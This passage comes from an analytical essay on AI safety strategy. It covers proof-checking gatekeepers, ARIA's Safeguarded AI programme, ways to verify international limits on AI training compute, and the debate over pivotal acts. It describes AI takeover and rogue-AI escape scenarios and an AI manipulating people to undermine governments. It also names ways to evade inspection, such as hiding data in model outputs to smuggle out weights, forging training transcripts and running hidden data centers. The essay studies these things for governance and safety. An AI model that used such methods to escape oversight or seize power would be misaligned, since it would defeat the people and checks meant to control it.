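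2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one of this kind, and prints its x.
3. This program is short. It might take 10,000 bits for the search and about 20 more to write down the number one million.
4. So a program of about 10,020 bits prints x, although the system has proved that no program of a million bits or fewer can. This is impossible.

The theorem is correct, but the obstacle it identifies has little to do with safety. The unprovable part is the claim that x is complex, and Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that proof systems cannot establish such claims beyond a certain level of complexity. Hasan's conclusion that a verifier must miss some safe cases of high complexity doesn't follow. For example, if a policy requires a car's speed to stay below 50 km/h, random sensor noise can make the speed log arbitrarily complex, but a program can still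 confirm that every speed in it is below 50.

Other theorems do show that no program can decide every question about every other program. This matters less for a gatekeeper, which can refuse whatever it can't verify, though it will then block some safe actions. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, as both groups of researchers propose. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a related limit in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. Under their strict definitions, a system that people trust never to make a false claim cannot always match human ability. Their result still allows for a useful system that sometimes declines to answer.

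### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed it and was its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set the aim of building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. Success was also meant to persuade the world that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

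ARIA had intended to pay for a specialized AI that would write the models and proofs. It canceled that part in November 2025 because, given recent AI progress, davidad now expected general models to gain most of these skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Nora Ammann, then the program's director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for the specialized AI went to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

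The program also changed its aim to making society more resilient because, Ammann writes, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become "less likely". ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems as well. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the program had been meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chatbot, in case companies did not release high-risk models openly, but companies then released such models.

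By December 2026 ARIA was spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The projects resemble the work on libsignal and open-source libraries described earlier, and they avoid most of the trouble with world models.

The results so far are mostly theory and tools. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 projects on the mathematics of models and specifications, seven of them finished. Together they are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for describing uncertain systems. One tool the program is meant to support is a certificate that a moving machine will stay within set limits. For example, if friction keeps a ball rolling in a bowl from gaining energy, and the ball starts with less energy than it needs to get over the rim, it can never escape. This can be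 shown without calculating the ball's path. For a complicated machine, an AI can search for a quantity that behaves like the ball's energy, and a much simpler program can check it.

Work on physical and business systems is at an earlier stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people who manage medicine supplies, built mathematical models of their work, and is now developing products with industrial partners. Another project, announced by the University of Oxford (2025), set out to give numerical guarantees for AI that runs business processes. ARIA's account of its progress does not include a gatekeeper controlling a working physical system. The best precedent for physical machines is an older program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Attackers repeatedly tried to break into vehicles with verified software, including a crewed helicopter, and the verified parts held up. The proofs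 covered only the software, and engineers and pilots remained responsible for the flying.

The program ends in late 2027. About two years after publishing the first plan, ARIA's staff judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and put their effort into other goals. This change is evidence about more than ARIA's budget, because the staff had strong reasons to believe in gatekeepers and had money to build one.

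### What would make every developer adopt it

A proof-checking gatekeeper would answer part of Yudkowsky's item 30, because people could use a plan they do not understand once a program had checked it against a description they do understand. The objection then applies to the description. People can write a reliable description of a tank or a processor. But to check a plan big enough to stop every other AI project, they would have to describe rival governments, companies and hostile AIs, and a bound like e + Td would be of little use.

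A gatekeeper also restrains only the AI behind it, so a careless developer who uses none is as dangerous as before. The design could therefore be pivotal only if everyone had to use it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that falling costs will encourage adoption. Developers can reuse the specifications and tools, which account for much of the expense, but must repeat safety tests for each new system. This could work for power companies and makers of medical devices, whose customers already demand evidence of safety. It is much less likely to work for a general assistant, because nobody can write its specification and a rival without a gatekeeper could offer something more capable.

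Tegmark and Omohundro would legally require every seller of sufficiently powerful chips to build in the check. They compare their system to the approval of new medicines, except that the hardware would enforce the rules. If every powerful chip in the world blocked unproved programs, a careless developer would have nowhere to run a dangerous one, which would be pivotal. But the decisive steps would be passing the laws, replacing the chips already in use and keeping secret factories from making others. An AI that writes proofs would make the rules easier to obey, but it would not get anyone to adopt them.

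Omohundro accepts much of this. In the discussion of Dickson's post, a commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet. Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge" and said that his designs for a safe final state need all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. He thought the greatest risk would come before that infrastructure was in place.

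The law would also have to specify what proof a chip must verify before it starts a training run. A proof that the training program never crashes would not show what the finished network will do, and Hatfield-Dodds expects nobody to manage the kind of proof that would. A limit on the amount of computation would be far easier to state and enforce. It would need no model of biology or human behavior, though governments would still need a way to confirm that other countries' chips obeyed it.

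## Checking that AI developers keep an agreement

Governments could agree to limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Among the cases considered here, this comes closest to burning all the GPUs, because it would bind careless developers as well as careful ones. But a government will hesitate to hold back its own companies if a rival might secretly break the agreement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US vice president, JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI work, partly because China might not pause too. Mathematics could help by giving each side ways to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

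According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that declared training runs happened as described and followed the rules, and that nobody was doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centers.

### Re-running part of a training run

Training adjusts a model's weights in a huge number of small steps, each based on a batch of data. An inspector could check a developer's account of a run by repeating all of it, but that would take as much computation as the original and might not settle the matter. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs starting from different random weights produce different but equally valid models, so there is no single right answer to compare against. A short stretch is easier to check, because repeating a few steps from the same saved weights with the same batches gives the same result apart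 from tiny rounding differences.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an inspection system that repeats only short stretches:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding and records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, the order of the data and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of all the weights. The inspector receives only hashes of these, so the developer keeps its secrets but cannot change the transcript later.
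3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and collect the recorded hashes.
4. The developer loads the transcript into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
5. The inspector picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. A program also checks that the transcript obeys the rules.

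Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors checking the world's chips would have a 90% chance of catching any forbidden training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. He assumed ten million chips and 1,000 examinations per inspector per year. A lower limit would require more inspectors, because a smaller run uses fewer chips and a random sample is more likely to miss them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed treaties with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. On Shavit's assumptions, the 10²⁴ limit would require about 2,300 inspectors.

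### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose a developer declares a run of 100,000 segments and 1% of them are false. The chance that 300 segments chosen at random are all genuine is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so an inspector who re-runs those 300 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. With the same share of false segments, 300 checks would still give a 95% chance of success for a run of a million segments, although they would cover only 0.03% of it. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance of success. If a single segment out of 100,000 is false, 300 checks will find it only 0.3% of the time.

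Sampling is therefore much better suited to checking a limit on total computation than a ban on a small step, such as brief training on forbidden data, because a developer hiding a large amount of training has to falsify many segments.

The 95% figure also holds only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the developer falls to about 78%. A cheating developer might find a false transcript that leads to the same weights as the real one, and researchers have defeated early versions of this kind of check. A government could also use more computation on the forgery than on the forbidden run.

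Shavit suggests making developers commit to their training data before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will record. This is hard to do when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is now common. *OVIG* (2026) divides a run into fixed intervals and replays them from committed starting points. *Training Witnesses* (2026) adds a chain of signed records in which the state at the end of each record must match the state at the start of the next. These methods make it harder to drop or alter a record, but a developer could still try to forge a whole consistent chain.

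### Computers that nobody declared

Inspectors can re-run every declared segment and still learn nothing about work that a developer left out, such as secret training between declared jobs. Measuring electricity is one way to detect such training. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers attached current sensors to an Nvidia H200, a data-center chip, to check what it was doing.

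Cankaya and colleagues have designed, but not built, a device meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving a data center. It records a hash of everything that passes through the cables connecting the data center to the outside. An inspector later picks hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data in a sealed facility and show that declared work produced it. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to one in secret, both reveal them, and the device combines the two, so neither side can steer the result if the other chose at random.

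A cheat could still hide messages in legitimate output, for the same reason that Christiano's genie could hide one in a valid proof. Rounding differences leave a little freedom in the text a model writes, perhaps 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At 2,000 tokens per second on each of 200,000 chips, this adds up to 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is the worst case, and software that always rounds in the same way would remove most of this freedom.

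Hidden data centers are harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually spot a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, an older data-center chip, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its size. A site with 1,000 has coolers like those on a supermarket or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If owners are hiding a site, inspectors can't rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

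An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so an undeclared site with 10,000 of them at full speed would complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. There would be no transcript to sample, because the owner would have declared nothing.

### Proving a computation without revealing it

Re-running segments requires a trusted cluster because no developer will hand its data and weights to a rival government. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that requirement. It convinces an inspector that somebody carried out a stated computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else. For a neural network, it works roughly like this:

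1. The developer publishes short fingerprints of the weights and data, so that it cannot swap them later.
2. Software rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. Most of a network's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum.
3. The developer proves the sums with the method that exposed the false claim about y × z, answering questions about formulas at random points.
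4. Some functions are awkward to write as arithmetic. For these, the developer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance.
5. The developer proves that the numbers it used match the published fingerprints.

Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving every step of a three-month run would take almost 250 years on the same hardware.

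Sampling would greatly reduce the computation needed for proofs. The developer could commit to all 100,000 segments, let the inspector choose 300, and prove only those. Proving that 0.3% of the run, at 1,000 times the original computation, would take three times the computation of the whole run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) guesses that developers could bear an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulators, and 20% with strong political support. Reducing the extra computation from 300% to 2% would require proofs that take about 150 times less computation.

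Some proofs do not cover the training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main calculations take about two minutes, however long the training lasted. But such a proof does not show how much computation went into the model, and a model trained to do badly on dangerous tasks would get a reassuring score. None of these proofs can show that the developer did not run something else on other chips.

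### Chips that enforce signed rules

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the inspector into the hardware. They would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. Suppose five states agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations without the approval of three of them. The system could work like this:

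1. Each guarantee processor contains the five states' public keys and installs a rule only if at least three of them have signed it.
2. During training, the processors count operations and exchange encrypted totals, so that nobody can hide a run by spreading it over many chips.
3. At the limit, the chips stop unless they receive a license with three valid signatures.
4. Every three months or so, the processor needs a signed update. Without one, it blocks the chip.
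5. If somebody opens the case, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys and can also destroy the chip.

No single state could change the rules on existing chips, but a state that makes its own chips could leave the agreement by producing new ones without the extra processor. The processor also could not determine what an owner intends, such as whether someone using an AI to search for software flaws means to fix them or exploit them.

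No complete system like this existed in 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Inspectors could already visit data centers, read power meters and examine cloud providers' records. A method for checking a chip's location is nearly ready. A signal covers at most 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A treaty would most need tamper-resistant counters, proofs of training and built-in off-switches, which still require research.

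Some of the technology needed for these checks already exists. Nvidia's H100 counts its own operations, checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, and can sign reports about the software it is running. But Nvidia built the counters to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips designed with guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier. Adding the processors to chips already in use would be faster, but they would be easier to defeat.

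### What an AI confined to mathematics and code could add

The guarantee processor's firmware is an excellent subject for a formal proof. Rival states would both have to trust it, it could be fairly small, and one of its most important properties is easy to state:

*For every sequence of messages, the processor installs a new rule only if at least three of the five listed keys have signed it.*

An American AI could write the proof and a Chinese team could check it with its own software, or the other way around, without either side trusting the other's AI. Proofs about libsignal took four weeks, so the proof might no longer take years. The signatures would still depend on cryptography that a mathematical AI might learn to break, so the design would need a way to replace them.

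A prover might also help to compare a chip with its design. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that describes the intended circuit. Inspectors would take sample chips apart and scan them, software would reconstruct the circuit, and a proof would show that it behaves as the design requires. If a factory had altered 1% of the chips, inspecting 300 would again give a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that the scan revealed the change. The scan might miss it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method sufficient against a highly capable adversary, who could, for example, alter a transistor's chemical impurities without changing the visible layout.

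Reducing the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs is another good target, because researchers can measure progress in seconds and a factor of 150 is a clear goal. The unsolved problem of forged transcripts is also a good target. Shavit has already written much of the specification: an honest transcript should pass with high probability, and no method using less than a set amount of computation should be able to produce a false one that passes. Somebody would still have to define how much a transcript must differ from an honest one to count as false. It would also be valuable for an AI to find a way to forge transcripts, as long as it did so before a treaty depended on them.

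The AI could not find a hidden data center, watch a factory or persuade a government to admit inspectors. It could not decide which limit would keep people safe, or how to respond to a country that broke it. A very strict agreement would not need the AI. Koopmanschap and Barten think that states could enforce one on declared chips by moving them all into monitored buildings and cutting the power wherever inspectors had doubts. Confirming that a building has no power takes no advanced mathematics. Better mathematics would matter most for an agreement that let companies keep using their chips and guard their secrets while proving that they obeyed the limit. Governments are much more likely to accept this kind of agreement than a very strict one.

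Such an agreement would still face Yudkowsky's objection that restrictions only delay disaster unless progress in hardware and software stops. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for dangerous abilities. If an advance cut that computation tenfold, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could do what used to take 100,000. Governments would then have to lower the limit and look for smaller sites. An AI that is excellent at mathematics and code might itself make such an advance, so the agreement would have to restrict its use in AI research.

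### Guardrails with nothing yet to inspect

In late 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI, but not in terms that an inspector could use. Their talks in Beijing in May had ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two governments held a dialogue on AI, though Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

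At their next summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it. None of these announcements set a limit on training.

Just before that summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Baker and colleagues point out that controls on a whole country affect harmless uses of the chips as well as the military uses the controls target.

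Shavit argued in 2023 that verification might give governments an alternative to such restrictions. If the United States and China could agree on permitted uses and check them, Washington would have less reason to deny China the chips altogether. Chinese companies would have a reason to accept monitoring in return for access, which is very valuable to them. But the restrictions could also push China to make more of its own chips, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to count.

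### Did verification make earlier arms treaties possible?

Baker and colleagues think that states may cooperate on extreme risks only if they can check one another's compliance. The history of arms control partly supports this. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect them from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests after failing to agree on inspections. The first agreements to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, covered launchers that each side could count from satellites. Later, under the START treaties, Russia and the United States let each other's inspectors examine missiles chosen at random.

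Verification has not always determined whether governments joined a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system of inspections, and ran a huge secret weapons program. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of sensors that works well, but it has never come into force because the United States and several other countries have not ratified it. Verification has therefore strongly influenced what governments agreed to limit and how far they could rely on one another, but it has not made them want a treaty. Shavit adds that very strict checks can make a treaty less attractive, so the best verification system may not be the most thorough one.

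Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theory model to estimate when an AI agreement would be stable. They conclude that it would be if a cheater had at most a 75% chance of winning the race before others caught up, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe 0, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is barely more than keeping the agreement. If faster detection cut the cheater's chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only about 0.68.

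Better verification can improve the 75%, but it cannot make leaders believe that the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If a government put that risk at 1%, cheating at the original odds would be worth about 1.11, and it would have a reason to break the agreement. The risk that leaders perceive can change quickly. The test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI disaster produced the same urgency, a mathematical AI might write new firmware and prove it correct within ten months, but most of the world's chips would still lack the hardware needed for enforcement. Governments would have to start with inspectors, power meters and satellites.

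## Whether safety needs a single decisive act

A treaty on AI training would need inspectors, diplomats and worried governments as well as proofs. By Yudkowsky's standard, the proofs would hardly count, because they would not by themselves stop a careless developer a year later. Other researchers reject that standard. They think safety, if it comes, will come from many contributions by many people, and some think the search for a single decisive act adds to the danger.

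### How large a contribution has to be

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Since 2021 researchers have used the term for events that settle a win or "drastically increase the probability of a win". Arbital explains "drastically" with a deck of cards in which the aces stand for superintelligences. Someone deals until an ace appears. A red ace is a good outcome, and a black ace is a catastrophe. Dealing 1% more slowly would not be pivotal, but raising the share of aces that are red from 10% to 90% would be, even though the dealing would continue.

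One of Arbital's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed. Arbital counts this as pivotal even though the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. It lists proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market as not pivotal, and treats a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

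So a pivotal act need not finish the job, and the definition doesn't require one person or company to carry it out. Arbital's definition is strict to stop people from justifying easy work by its remote effects. Suppose a researcher with a grant to prevent human extinction writes about truck drivers losing their jobs to AI. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Each step is possible, but so many other things affect growth that the paper would make almost no difference.

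A threshold for decisive acts can exclude small contributions that add up to a large one. Forty measures that each raised the chance of a good future by one percentage point would take it from 50% to 90%, but a funder who paid only for pivotal acts would fund none of them. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one commenter argues that the term creates an artificial gap between kinds of action and encourages heroic plans, even though people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes.

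### Why no theorem stops a rival

The best reply is that the small measures will not add up to enough, because none of them affects the developer who causes the disaster. Suppose a careless developer has the chips, money and ideas to build a dangerous system. Others can take away something it needs, for instance by destroying its chips. They can change its decision through persuasion, law or threats. Or they can protect everyone else so well that its system does no harm.

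These are all physical or social tasks. A theorem changes what people know, but it affects the developer only if somebody acts on it. An AI that took that action itself would have to predict how materials, machines and people respond, including people trying to outwit it, and that would require knowing far more than mathematics and code.

This argument assumes that the AI itself must act. But people can pass laws, install software and inspect buildings, and if all they lack is a proof, then a proof is enough. Yudkowsky answers, as in item 7, that they also lack a way to overcome their rivals' resistance. That is a judgment about politics, which mathematics can't settle.

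Code is a partial exception, since it has effects as soon as somebody runs it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch lists ways a company with a safe AGI might force others to stop. The company could hack into their computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run mass media campaigns against them, or threaten them. The robots, campaigns and threats require a detailed understanding of matter or people. Hacking requires much less, and the AI systems of 2026 are very good at it.

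Hacking would probably not stop anyone for long. A developer with offline backups could restore its work, and after the first attack others would disconnect their most important machines. A government might treat the attack as an act of war. An AI capable of such attacks would not be passively safe either.

### Critch's objections to planning a pivotal act

Critch had heard dozens of people argue that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy other projects' hardware. They reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the other projects were allowed to continue, one of them would eventually build a lethal system.

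Critch accepts the premises with one change, that the *world* would be allowing the other projects to continue. The conclusion then no longer follows, because others besides the group could stop them. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and the outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

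He also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. They would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, and increasingly hard to trust one another as the staff grew and changed. Once they had a powerful tool, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing employees, fear for their own safety, and race faster and less carefully.

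Critch wants humanity to have devices that can shut AI down by disabling computers with an electromagnetic pulse, for use if an AI escapes or a country develops one recklessly. But he objects to AI companies planning this.

Critch's alternative, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about the change together. His example is an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet much more secure and use a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and several states installed them in their own territory. Critch doesn't predict that the process would succeed, only that it would be safer and more practical than one laboratory doing everything.

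### Replies from the other side

Yudkowsky answered that the immune system was too vague to evaluate. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He thought Critch's plan seemed gentler than burning all GPUs only because it left out the details. This criticism of the example is fair, because a network that can disable any computer in the world is a dangerous weapon whoever builds it.

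A commenter found a further difficulty in the detector:

- If it is imprecise and reacts quickly, it will shut down ordinary computers everywhere.
- If it is imprecise and reacts slowly, rogue AIs will escape notice.
- If it is precise and nobody ever updates it, its designers must have got it right before seeing the newest AI.
- If it is precise because people keep updating it, an AI can attack the people and computers that produce the updates.

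Another commenter, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, described how to protect the rest of the network. The machines that inspect internet traffic would send only short, fixed-format alerts to an isolated supervisor, and would signal perhaps 100 times a second that they were still running. An AI confined to mathematics and code could prove much of this design correct. But both commenters doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" refers to any specific behavior. Until somebody defines it, there is no theorem to prove about the detector.

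Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended pivotal acts at greater length. He distinguished an action that is unlikely to *cause* harm from one that is unlikely to be *followed* by harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators blocked some tests. This prevented any harm from faulty tests, but the resulting lack of testing did much more damage. A laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may likewise avoid causing a disaster but fail to prevent one. Bensinger expected careful developers to be slower than careless ones, and worried that each extra participant would slow them further. He also thought flaws are harder to find in plans with many layers.

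Bensinger was happy for people to study processes, and he wanted pivotal acts gentler than burning GPUs. He suggested running thousands of fast simulations of the best human thinkers, who could watch the world's AI projects and intervene in a more targeted way. He and Critch's side still disagreed widely about the odds. Bensinger thought that if humanity was saved, there was a 2–5% chance that a process would be what saved it, while a commenter who disagreed with him gave about the same odds to a planned pivotal act.

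They traced part of the disagreement to whether AI ability will grow smoothly. Bensinger thought general intelligence is a distinct invention that, once it works, will work across many fields. He compared this to multiplication, where it is easier to build a machine that handles numbers of any length than one that handles two and four digits but fails on three. If he is right, there may be little time between the first useful systems and the first lethal ones, and a process that needs years of negotiation will be too late. If ability grows smoothly, people can respond to each generation of systems before the next one arrives.

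### Christiano's case for many smaller contributions

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Paul Christiano accepts that misaligned AI could take over the world but calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He expected the smoother path and thought that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways at once. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up what he called the "free energy", meaning the easy gains that a rogue AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if defenders' AI has already found and fixed most software flaws, a rogue AI with the same skill will find few left to exploit.

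He also argued that a company strong enough to burn every GPU could dictate terms to every government, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Persuading governments to restrict AI by ordinary political means might be unlikely, but he thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did. He replied to item 30 that in almost every field of research, checking an idea is far easier than coming up with it.

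The evidence since then is mixed. AI advanced alignment theory by disproving ARC's stronger conjecture, and defenders have used it to find thousands of software flaws. But his claim about checking holds much better for proofs than for research proposals. In the *TASTE* experiment, even experienced researchers often disagreed at first about which proposals were better.

On Arbital's view, each of these contributions would be one more input to a large pool. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the work the AI takes over. Suppose a research program would take people ten years, with 60% of the time going into proofs and code. An AI that did that part instantly would cut the program to four years, or to one year if the share were 90%. An AI that made a whole field ten times faster would be more than one input among many. But however good the AI becomes at proofs and code, the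 program will take at least as long as the work it cannot do.

### If adoption sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks with easily checked results and how well it does open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced. They still call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will.

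Their example is medicine, where some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They treat this delay as the start of the analysis, and want to know how to make trials faster without giving up safety.

They think many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, wrongly assume that a powerful enough system will overcome such obstacles. The demand for a pivotal act rests on a similar assumption, that one superior system will settle the future. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. They want many kinds of defense, including much more work on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

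If they are right, gradual help has more time to work, but slow adoption also delays that help, as it does for proved software. An attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone else, so slow institutions are reassuring about an AI that needs them to gain power, but much less so about one that breaks into them.

The delay depends heavily on how many organizations have to change. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, expect to change their own encryption years before the rest of the world does. Measures that only a few AI companies must adopt could therefore arrive much sooner than those everyone must adopt.

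### Whether gradual help would come in time

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought the chance was roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did.

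In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at about one in three on the current path. He thought no single existing approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. He hoped AI systems would find the solution themselves during a period of very rapid progress.

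Other well-informed people expect more time. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil gave about 20%. Neither thought this difference changed the conclusion that the world needs a serious plan.

The benefit of safety measures depends on how soon they take effect. If the chance of a takeover over three years is 50%, spread evenly, the risk is about 20.6% a year. A package of small measures that halved the yearly risk from the first day would cut the total to about 28%. If the package took effect after one year, the total would be 36%, and after two years 43%. If it took effect after three years, it would prevent nothing in that period. Christiano thinks that much of the risk lies toward the end of the three years, which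 would give the measures a little longer to take effect. Even so, guarantee processors would spread too slowly to help much. Security work at a handful of AI companies could help sooner.

Christiano recommends that AI companies stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, a company that slowed down for safety could have its system stolen by someone who would not slow down, such as the Chinese government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of the algorithm work, "I think they should stop that right now." Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen. A pause would give the smaller contributions time to take effect, and companies could carry it out without AI.

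He also warned that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing an AI out of control or a government abusing its power. Critch's proposal depends on many institutions agreeing, which gives such an AI many disagreements to exploit. This is a strong reason to complete as much of the process as possible before such an AI exists.

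The two sides have moved closer together since 2022. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, write in *The Problem* (2025) that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. They want governments to act, and an effective response would take many governments. Such a response would resemble a pivotal process, though a far stricter one than most people who favor gradual measures have in mind.

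### When safety needs several things at once

Bensinger compared a pivotal act to a very specific key for a very specific lock, and added that people must do many specific things for the future to go well. If so, it is odd to dismiss one of them for not being enough on its own.

Suppose safety requires four conditions: researchers know how to align a powerful system, thieves cannot steal it, governments limit what others build, and people react in time when something goes wrong. If each has an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. An AI that raised the chance of preventing theft to 90% would bring the total to about 11%, a gain of five points, which is far too small to be pivotal.

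Now suppose that other people had already raised the other three conditions to 90%. The same improvement in security would take the total from 36% to 66%. The AI's work would be the same in both cases, but its contribution would look minor in the first and large in the second. People who judge each contribution before the other conditions have improved will tend to conclude that nothing is worth doing.

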